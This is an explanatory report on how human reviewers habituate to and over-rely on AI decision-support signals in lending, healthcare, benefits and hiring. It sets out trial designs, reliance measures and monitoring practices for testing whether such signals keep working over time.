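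Overreliance may rise over time because a long, dull task makes people complacent, or because they come to trust the model more. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues gave some participants ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Overreliance still rose among those who saw explanations of the model's predictions, but fell slightly among those who didn't. Average overreliance was higher with the short sessions in one analysis and not significantly different in another. Participants were annoyed by the number of sessions, so splitting up the work may not have made it less tiring.

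### Alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. According to the review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, clinicians override a median of 87% of these alerts, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention to alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. If a patient has taken the same two drugs safely for years, overriding an alert about the combination may be right every time.

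Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. If clinicians were overloaded, they would accept fewer reminders when they received more at once. If they were becoming desensitised, they would accept a new reminder less often as the months passed.

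The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient was five percentage points higher. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time.

The 30% figure implies that an extra reminder can reduce the total number of useful responses. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of reminders when they get one per visit.

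| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 19.6% | 59 |
| 4 | 13.7% | 55 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 48 |

After three reminders, adding another loses more responses than it gains. This calculation assumes the association is causal, which the study can't establish. Clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for how ill their patients were.

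Other hospital evidence does show a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about painkillers that might not suit a patient's genes. Clinicians were more likely to override each additional warning, and more likely to accept one when a long time had passed between prescriptions (the cut-off was 409 days). The break from warnings may have helped, but clinicians may also have been more willing to dismiss a warning about a drug the patient had recently tolerated.

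### Two hundred files a day

A lender can work out how much an officer would learn from a warning before adding it to the screen. Suppose the model's recommendation is wrong in 20 of the 200 files she handles each day, and the lender is choosing between a warning that appears on 60% of files and one that appears on 5%.

| | Warning on 60% | Warning on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Files with the warning | 120 | 10 |
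| Wrong recommendations among them | 16 | 6 |
| Chance that a marked file is wrong | 13% | 60% |
| Wrong recommendations among unmarked files | 4 of 80 (5%) | 14 of 190 (7%) |
| Time to check every marked file, at three minutes each | 6 hours | 30 minutes |

Even before any warning appears, she knows that one file in ten is wrong. The broad warning raises the chance that a marked file is wrong only to 13%, so she has little reason to treat it differently. If she checks the first five marked files, there is a 49% chance that all five are fine. With the narrow warning, that chance is 1%, so she quickly learns that checking marked files is worth her time.

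A warning alone justifies overriding a model that is right 90% of the time only if the ratio *w* / *r*, introduced earlier, is above 9. The ratio is 1.4 for the broad warning and 13.5 for the narrow one.

The broad warning covers more of the mistakes, which would be an advantage if she had time to check all 120 files. But she has only two hours, enough to check 40 of them and find about five mistakes. With the narrow warning, she would find six mistakes in half an hour and could use the remaining time to check 30 unmarked files, where she would find about two more.

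She would also get used to the broad warning much sooner. The students in the app experiment each saw about 71 permission screens in three weeks. The officer would pass that number on her first day with the broad warning and on her eighth day with the narrow one. However, nobody has shown that loan officers get used to warnings as quickly as the students did.

Reducing the number of warnings helps only if the lender keeps the right ones. If the lender put warnings on ten random files a day, about one of those files would contain a mistake, and the officer would be right to ignore the warnings.

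### Ways to make a signal last

#### Change its look

The three-week app experiment makes varying the warning the best-supported way to keep a signal noticed. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), by much of the same team, had already found that varying warnings reduced habituation, measured by brain scans of 25 people and mouse movements of 80 others. Neither paper followed participants for months, and in the app experiment people still became less likely to reject forbidden apps even when the warning kept changing.

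Changing a signal's appearance can help with habituation but not with learned distrust. If nine warnings in ten are false alarms, an officer will soon learn to ignore them whatever colour they are. Changes in appearance also suit occasional warnings better than provenance markers. An officer can scan a file quickly because "inferred" always looks the same, and changing the marker's colour every day would make scanning slower.

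#### Show it only when it matters

The hospital evidence supports this method most directly. The review with the 87% override rate describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system, cut the number of alerts by 75%, and found that clinicians accepted them better. About 12 alerts per admission remained. Only about four of the original 48 were significant, so most of the remaining 12 were probably still unnecessary.

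A lender can start by removing repeated warnings. Once the officer has asked for a payslip, the warning about unverified income can disappear until the payslip arrives. The warning could also appear only when the problem affects the decision. Unverified income matters when the estimated default risk is 9% and the limit is 8%, but probably not when the risk is 1%.

People may approve of frequent warnings without acting on them. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems in replies, such as overconfidence or possibly invented facts. The tool recorded its flags without showing them for the first week, then displayed them in the second, when it flagged 43.9% of replies.

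Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, and 33 thought the number of flags was about right. But people asked for sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after only 10.8% of flagged replies, compared with 8.7% when the flags were hidden, and the difference was not statistically significant. People received up to $40 for rating the flags, which probably made them pay more attention than usual. They may also have checked some claims outside the chatbot, which the tool couldn't record.

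The signal was visible for only one week, which is too short to measure habituation. The result shows that a signal can have little effect on behaviour even while people notice and like it. Similarly, the warning about discrimination did not stop professionals from using a biased model the first time they saw the warning.

Selective warnings can also lead users to trust output without a warning too much. Some users treated "No issues detected" as confirmation that a reply was accurate, and one wrote that it "makes me trust the information more". In the lender's example, 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations have no narrow warning. The screen should therefore show no mark on files without a warning, rather than a green tick, and training should include examples of mistakes that the warning missed.

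#### Require an answer

Software can stop a case from proceeding until the reviewer responds to a warning. This guarantees a response, but not a meaningful one. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of them and had to choose a reason from a list each time. In 88% of the overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Clinicians may have sincerely planned to do these things, but the click doesn't show whether they did.

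*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviews three measures: requiring clinicians to give reasons, ranking alerts by severity, and using software to suppress alerts a clinician usually ignores. Studies have shown each to be workable, but only at single sites. A compulsory step can also discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop*, people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value.

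It is better to ask the officer a question she can answer only by looking at the evidence. She has to open the payslip to answer "What monthly income does the payslip show?", but she can click "I have checked the income" without opening it. If each answer takes 30 seconds, she would spend five minutes a day on the narrow warning and an hour on the broad one, so compulsory questions are practical only where warnings are already rare.

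#### Delay the advice

An office can also hold back the model's output until the reviewer has thought about the case. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make people think before they accept advice. The original study, *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), tested several such designs on decisions about nutrition. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that those designs together reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations straight away. Because the results were combined, it is hard to tell how well each design worked.

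Kokje and colleagues ran their own experiments, in which people judged whether two photos showed the same face, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the advice, and did so for 26.5% of the pairs. They followed the advice more when they had asked for it, probably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct advice. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always visible.

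In another experiment, 86 people made a first decision and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The table shows mistakes as a share of all decisions.

| Type of mistake | Advice always shown | Advice shown after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Followed wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
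| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant. When the AI correctly contradicted people, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time, so asking for a first decision made some of them hard to correct. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance but cause underreliance. But in this experiment, people failed to use correct advice in fewer decisions overall, because they had often reached the right answer without it.

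Showing advice only after a disagreement also keeps the advice rare. People saw it in about 15% of cases, and the AI was right in nearly two-thirds of those, so a disagreement was worth a second look. But when the person and the AI made the same mistake, nothing on the screen prompted the person to reconsider, which is another reason for managers to check a sample of agreements.

Each of these experiments was a single online study with non-experts, so they don't show whether the benefit lasts. An officer who has to record a first judgment on 200 files a day might start typing "approve" out of habit, without reading the files.

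#### Plant test cases

An office can add files with known errors to the normal workload and see whether reviewers catch them. Zhang and colleagues placed exactly one wrong prediction in every block of five to measure overreliance. Overreliance mostly rose, so the errors didn't keep people alert. But participants didn't know about this arrangement, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when reviewers expect planted errors and are told how they did.

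The experiment in which people predicted strangers' incomes offers some indirect support for giving loan officers feedback on whether they were right. When participants got this feedback after every case, their confidence drifted less towards the AI's. Loan officers rarely get it from their ordinary files.

Suppose the lender plants two altered copies of closed files among each officer's 200 daily files. Officers know that the lender does this but not which files are planted. As soon as an officer decides a planted file, the screen reveals the error, and the software blocks any letter from going out. She gets about ten clear lessons a week, and the planted files make up 1% of the files she reviews.

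The planted errors need to vary, because if every planted file has a mistyped income, officers will become good at finding mistyped incomes and may overlook a missing employment contract. The results can also help explain why officers respond less to a warning. If they open its details less often but catch as many planted errors as before, justified trust is a plausible explanation. A drop in the number of errors they catch is a problem for the lender whatever the cause.

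### What may carry over to credit, welfare and hiring

No published study appears to follow loan officers, caseworkers or recruiters for weeks or months to see whether they keep noticing a boundary signal. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that even outside these sectors, most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. The longer ones it lists concern trust and learning among people such as chess players and logistics professionals.

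Long studies in the three sectors measure outcomes other than whether people keep noticing a signal. The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills ran for 16 months and counted children's injuries. Allegheny County (2019) evaluated its screening score by its effects on accuracy, workload, disparities and consistency. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the slides for the small-business lending study, lists loans approved in 2024 as the sample and profit as the outcome. A signal could lose its effect halfway through any of these periods without changing the main result much.

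The closest evidence on hiring comes from university admissions, where officers also choose among many applicants. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score on 19,545 applications during one admissions cycle. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favourable score made little difference to who got in. Officers may have read the score and given it little weight, or they may have stopped looking at it. Lee and colleagues also describe research on judges in Virginia who used risk scores less over time, and it is similarly unclear whether those judges gave the scores less weight or stopped looking at them.

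Habituation very probably carries over, because it is a basic response to repetition and not specific to phone apps or hospital software, but its speed may differ. Students rejecting four forbidden permissions had a simpler task than an officer weighing a 9% default risk, and the officer faces real consequences if she misses something. But she also sees far more warnings and can't investigate every one.

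The finding that people respond less to many repeated alerts is likely to apply to caseworkers and loan officers too. Like clinicians, they handle one case after another under time pressure and often have information about the case that the software lacks. The exact rates transfer less well because a clinician may see the same patient for years, while a loan officer may see an applicant once. The face-matching results are weaker evidence for these jobs because participants had no interviews, documents or local knowledge.

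An office can look for habituation by checking its logs for the recovery that Vance and colleagues found. If officers respond to a warning more often for a few days after a holiday and then return to their previous rate, habituation is a likely cause. The pattern isn't proof, since people also come back rested. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) treats the effect of earlier exposure as a quantity to estimate. A stronger test of that effect would switch the warning off for a week for randomly chosen officers, then compare their responses with those of the other officers when it returns. The two groups would be similar except for their recent exposure to the warning.

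## Testing the signals before and after launch

Switching a warning off for randomly chosen officers is a small experiment on habituation. A fuller experiment can show whether a signal improves decisions and whether it still does after months of use.

### The procedure

The lender should first check that any marks the model itself writes are true, since testing officers' reactions can't show whether they are. It can then test the signal in five steps.

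1. Choose the outcome and write it down before the test begins. It could be the share of correct decisions or the money lost through wrong ones. Overreliance and underreliance can then help to explain the result.
2. Include files on which the lender knows the model is wrong. If the model errs in one file out of ten, an officer who reviews 40 files will meet only about four errors.
3. Randomly assign officers, not files, to a screen with the signal or the same screen without it.
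4. Run the test long enough for officers' behaviour to change.
5. Launch the signal if it helps, and keep measuring.

The second step can mislead a lender that adds too many errors. Suppose a warning has these effects.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow a right recommendation | 90% | 85% |
| Officers reject a wrong recommendation | 30% | 50% |
| Correct decisions if half the recommendations are wrong | 60% | 67.5% |
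| Correct decisions if one in ten is wrong | 84% | 81.5% |

The warning looks excellent in a test where the model is wrong half the time, but it would make ordinary work worse, so the lender must weight the results by the model's real error rate. Weighting still assumes that officers behave the same way in both settings, and an officer who finds an error in every second file will soon become suspicious. It is safer to add only a few errors and test more files.

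### Four effects of a signal

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, by Wang and Baiocchi, sets out a way to measure changes in behaviour by comparing people who get an algorithm's advice with people who don't. The same method works for a signal if everyone gets the advice and only some people see the signal.

Let *Y* be reviewers' average accuracy at a particular time, such as the start of the third month. It depends on what they have seen so far:

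- *Y*(always): the signal on every case up to now
- *Y*(never): no signal on any case
- *Y*(first): no signal until now, when it appears for the first time
- *Y*(removed): the signal on every earlier case, but not on this one

| Effect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | *Y*(always) − *Y*(never) | 75% − 74% = +1 point |
| Immediate, δ | *Y*(first) − *Y*(never) | 80% − 74% = +6 points |
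| Habituation, Δ | *Y*(always) − *Y*(first), which equals τ − δ | 75% − 80% = −5 points |
| Skilling, λ | *Y*(removed) − *Y*(never) | 71% − 74% = −3 points |

In this example, the signal raises accuracy by 6 points on first use but by only 1 point among officers who have had it for three months, so the habituation effect is −5. A one-day test would have made the signal look six times as useful as it is. The skilling effect of −3 means that officers who lose the signal do worse than colleagues who never had it. They may have stopped checking incomes unless they saw a warning, which would matter if the software failed.

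Here, "habituation effect" means any result of repeated exposure, including not only a weakening response but also growing trust in the model and learning to use the signal well.

The lender also has to measure the signal's immediate effect in the third month, with officers who are seeing it for the first time. Suppose the benefit falls from 6 points in the first month to 1 point in the third for officers who have seen the signal throughout, while newcomers in the third month gain 4 points, perhaps because the applications have changed. That change then accounts for 2 points of the 5-point fall, and repeated exposure accounts for the other 3.

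The remedy to try depends on how the signal's effect changes over time. If a signal does harm at first but helps later, officers need practice before they use it on real applicants. If it helps at first and then fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training or showing it only on the cases where it helps most. They also recommend interviewing the reviewers to learn why the benefit faded, since the direction of the effects doesn't explain it.

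### Staggered starts and stops

The lender needs several randomly chosen groups because no officer can both always have the signal and never have it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people start using the tool and others stop, with the start and stop times staggered. They also derive a formula for the group sizes that minimize the worst-case error. For 60 officers and three months, the formula gives roughly these numbers.

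| Group | Officers | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 13 | Off | Off | Off |
| Always | 11 | On | On | On |
| Start in month 2 | 10 | Off | On | On |
| Start in month 3 | 11 | Off | Off | On |
| Stop in month 2 | 7 | On | Off | Off |
| Stop in month 3 | 8 | On | On | Off |

In the third month, comparing "always" with "never" gives the global effect, comparing "start in month 3" with "never" gives the immediate effect, and comparing "stop in month 3" with "never" gives the skilling effect. Comparing "always" with "start in month 3" gives the habituation effect. The lender should use only the first few files after each switch to measure the immediate and skilling effects, because by the end of the month the "start in month 3" group will have seen the signal many times.

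The design needs many officers. If their accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error for the global effect in the third month is about 4 points, far too wide to detect a gain of 1 point. Putting 30 officers in "always" and 30 in "never" would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points, but the trial could no longer measure the other three effects. Comparing each officer with her own accuracy before the trial would help, as would having the software supplier run the trial across several lenders.

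Officers also talk to each other. An officer who sees the warning may tell a colleague who doesn't see it what it usually means, which may change how the colleague works. The lender can reduce this problem by assigning whole branches to each group, but it then needs enough branches to compare the groups.

#### Why randomising each file gives a biased answer

Showing the signal on a random half of each officer's files lets testers compare her decisions with and without it. But she sees the signal only half as often as she would after launch, so she has less chance to tire of it or come to depend on it.

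Wang and Baiocchi worked out the bias for three simple models of behaviour. In one, people come to follow the algorithm more with exposure. In another, each mistake they see makes them follow it less, and in the third they learn to tell its good advice from its bad. If *p* is the share of cases with the signal, a long trial in any of these models gives on average

τ − (1 − *p*)Δ

instead of τ. For the example above, with the signal on half the files, this is 1 − 0.5 × (−5) = 3.5 points. The lender would expect a gain of 3.5 points and get 1. If people learn to use a signal better over time, Δ is positive and the trial underestimates the benefit.

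All three models omit any effect of past exposure on cases without the signal. If past exposure makes officers worse at those cases, as in the example, the files without the signal become an unfairly weak comparison, which makes the signal look even better.

Randomising files has an advantage for small offices, because differences between officers cancel out. In the simulations of growing deference, the staggered design needed more than about 175 reviewers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising files did when past exposure mattered a lot, and more than about 3,700 when it mattered little. A lender with 60 officers may therefore get a closer estimate by randomising files, but it can't tell from that estimate whether the benefit will last.

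Evidence on how much past exposure matters in real work is limited. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied a judge who received risk scores for a random selection of 1,891 pretrial cases. They found no statistically significant evidence that the scores in the previous day's hearings affected the judge's later decisions. But they studied only one judge, and the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

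How often a model issues warnings can also change the result of a trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports a simulation in which moving the threshold at which a model flags a case changed the measured effect on decisions. A lender should therefore test the signal at the threshold it will use after launch.

#### How rarely trials measure change

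Wang and Baiocchi found 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in papers published from January 2023 to June 2026. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted afterwards. Three-quarters took place in artificial settings, and the median trial had 28 decisions per person, a number a loan officer might make in one morning.

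The count is approximate. An AI tool searched and screened the papers, and one of the researchers corrected its answers on this question for 36 trials. She would not have seen papers that the tool wrongly excluded.

### The Colorado unemployment-benefits trial

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI drafting tool with Colorado's labour department. The trial did not test signals that separate a model's inference from a human decision, but it is unusually useful for anyone planning a test because it included several comparisons that offices often use one at a time.

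When a worker and her former employer disagree about why the worker left, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics for these questions, such as how the employer responded to a safety complaint. The adjudicator chose from these topics or typed her own instructions, and a second model drafted questions that she could edit.

The researchers selected 200 historical claims from people who had quit their jobs. Eight adjudicators each handled about ten claims a week, alternating between a week with the tool and a week without it. The researchers randomized which came first. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted midway.

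Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. Their 1,598 comparisons also included unedited drafts and the questions the department had originally sent.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did adjudicators like the tool? | All eight called it useful, and six would use it regularly |
| Did it save time? | 4 seconds per draft on average, not statistically significant |
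| Did they ask more questions? | 4.3 on average with the tool, 3.8 without |
| Were drafts better with the tool than without? | No significant difference in 750 comparisons |
| Were unedited AI drafts better than the historical ones? | Reviewers preferred the AI's in 54% of 90 comparisons and the historical ones in 31%, not statistically significant |
| Were unaided drafts from the trial better than the historical ones? | Reviewers preferred the trial drafts in 56% of 105 comparisons and the historical ones in 26% |

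Adjudicators in the trial wrote equally good questions with and without the AI tool, in about the same time, although half of them had said that it saved time. An agency that had only surveyed its staff, or only compared the AI's drafts with old ones, would probably have bought the tool.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the trial's unaided drafts were better than the historical ones. The eight adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, since the department didn't choose them at random. They also worked under better conditions, with no backlog and all the facts on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (a Hawthorne effect). The trial can't separate these explanations. The researchers excluded claims that the eight had originally handled, so the old drafts all came from other people, and a difference in skill alone could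 explain the gap.

The weekly switching may also have hidden a benefit. Adjudicators could have learned from the tool which topics to ask about, then used that knowledge in their weeks without it. This effect, which Wang and Baiocchi call positive skilling, would make the comparison group look better. A comparison with adjudicators who never had the tool would have shown whether it happened.

The average may also hide differences between people. Two adjudicators said that the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts without it had been weaker than their colleagues'. The researchers suggest that the tool could make decisions more consistent and help new staff during a backlog. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers.

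The adjudicators used only 22% of the AI's drafts unchanged, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. Magesh and colleagues therefore found no evidence of overreliance. However, they didn't plant errors in the drafts, so they couldn't measure how often adjudicators missed them. They also didn't follow the claims to see whether better questions led to faster or more accurate decisions.

To test a boundary signal, such as a provenance marker, a lender should compare staff who see it with colleagues who work at the same time, on the same new screen, without it. If the lender compares this year's decisions with last year's, it may credit the signal with an improvement that came from a tidier screen or a smaller workload. The lender should measure satisfaction separately, which still matters because people may refuse to use a signal they hate.

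### Measuring reliance

A lender can see from the outcome whether decisions improved. To find out why, the lender also has to measure how officers used the advice, and some common measures don't distinguish good use from bad.

Suppose two officers each judge the same 100 files before seeing the model's recommendation. Each is right on 70, and the model is right on 80. They disagree with the model on the same 30 files, and the model is right on 20 of them. After seeing the recommendation, each officer switches to the model's answer on 18 of the 30.

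| Measure | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: final decision matches the model | 88% | 88% |
| Switching: adopts the model's answer after disagreeing | 60% | 60% |
| Overreliance: follows the model when it is wrong | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong at first, switches to the model's right answer | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Right at first, keeps her answer when the model is wrong | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
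| Correct final decisions | 76% | 82% |

Agreement and switching are identical, although Officer B makes six more correct decisions. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Weight of advice, a measure that Ibrahim and colleagues describe for numerical estimates, has the same problem. If an officer first puts an applicant's default risk at 5%, sees the model's estimate of 9% and settles on 8%, she has moved three-quarters of the way toward the model's estimate, possibly away from the correct one.

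The two measures based on first answers, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, are more informative. They leave out the ten files on which the officer and the model made the same mistake, so the lender still needs the final accuracy.

#### Two kinds of loss

Officer A does not necessarily trust the model too much, even with an overreliance rate of 80%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

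The method compares each officer with an ideal officer who makes the best use of the available information. Suppose the evidence in the files divides the 30 disagreements into three groups of ten, in which the model is right on 10, 7 and 3. The ideal officer can see which group a file belongs to, but not whether the model is right on that file. She follows the model in the first two groups and keeps her own answer in the third. She gets 10 + 7 + 7 = 24 of the disagreements right, plus the 60 files on which she and the model were both right from the start, for a total of 84.

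She follows the model in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If she could follow it in only 18, as Officers A and B did, she would keep her own answer on two files from the middle group and average 83.2 correct decisions. Officer A's loss of 8 decisions then has two parts:

- Reliance loss, from following the model too often or too rarely: 84 − 83.2 = 0.8
- Discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong files: 83.2 − 76 = 7.2

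Officer A follows the model slightly too rarely. Telling her to change how much she trusts it would improve her decisions only a little, but a signal that helped her recognise the third group could improve them a lot. Officer B has the same reliance loss but a discrimination loss of only 1.2.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school entrance questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people overrely on the AI. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal person could barely have improved on it. That experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together than either alone.

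The method can also measure results in money instead of the number of correct decisions, which suits a lender that loses far more when a borrower defaults than when it wrongly refuses a loan.

Its weakness is that the ideal officer is hard to estimate. Real files are all different, so if the calculation matches past cases too closely, she will appear to know things nobody could have known. Guo and colleagues checked their results by grouping similar cases. A lender would need first answers and known outcomes for many files, and could start with the simpler measures in the table.

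### What to monitor after launch

Officers, applicants and models all change after a trial. A lender can keep measuring the global effect by withholding the signal from a small random group of officers for a few more months. If the trial showed a large benefit, withholding the signal could harm applicants, so the lender should make the comparison on closed files instead.

The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log each override with its reason and to set target accuracy rates and tolerances in advance. It also suggests "mystery shopping", using deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, makes similar suggestions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). These include measuring reaction times, auditing a sample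 of decision logs (for example 10%), and periodically testing people without the system, where falling scores could reveal a loss of skill.

#### Overrides by confidence level

A single override rate can hide a change. Suppose a benefits office has the same number of claims at each of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Model wrong | Overrides in month 1 | Overrides in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
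| 60% | 40% | 30% | 17% |
| 80% | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| 95% | 5% | 4% | 16% |

Adjudicators override about 16% of recommendations in both the first month and the sixth. In the first month, they override most often where the model is least reliable. By the sixth, the confidence display seems to make no difference to which recommendations they override. They may have stopped looking at it or learned that its figures are no longer accurate. The office should recalculate the model's error rates before retraining anyone.

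*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on human review of AI-built software, recommends comparing override rates with measured error rates. The office should do this at each confidence level. At 95% confidence, adjudicators now override 16% of recommendations although only 5% are wrong, so at least 11 of every 16 overrides replace a correct recommendation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections.

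#### Time per case

Times are easiest to interpret alongside planted files with known errors.

| Pattern | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Less time, same share of planted errors caught | Officers have become quicker | Whether this also holds for long files |
| Less time, fewer planted errors caught | Officers are skimming or have too many files | Files assigned per hour |
| More time, no more errors caught | The signal adds clutter, or cases have become harder | Times for officers without the signal |
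| Long reviews for high scores, seconds for low ones | The model is in effect rejecting people | A random sample of low-scoring files |

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows the last pattern. A recruiting manager sees candidates marked red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The employer can detect this by measuring review times and counting overrides separately for each colour.

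Small samples can make an officer look better or worse than she is. If she usually catches 80% of planted errors and gets 40 planted files in a month, her score could easily fall between 68% and 92%. Combining the results of 20 such officers shrinks the margin from about 12 points to about 3. The lender can therefore detect a general decline within a month, but should wait longer before drawing conclusions about one officer.

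Override logs leave out cases where the reviewer agreed with the model, so the lender should keep auditing a sample of those cases, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends. Complaints are a weaker source because applicants may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences. A month without complaints therefore isn't evidence that the decisions were right.

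Any update to the model or the screen can make earlier results out of date. A more accurate model gives officers fewer chances to practise catching errors, and a new layout can revive attention that had faded. After an update, the lender should repeat a short version of the trial with closed files and no longer rely on the old figures.
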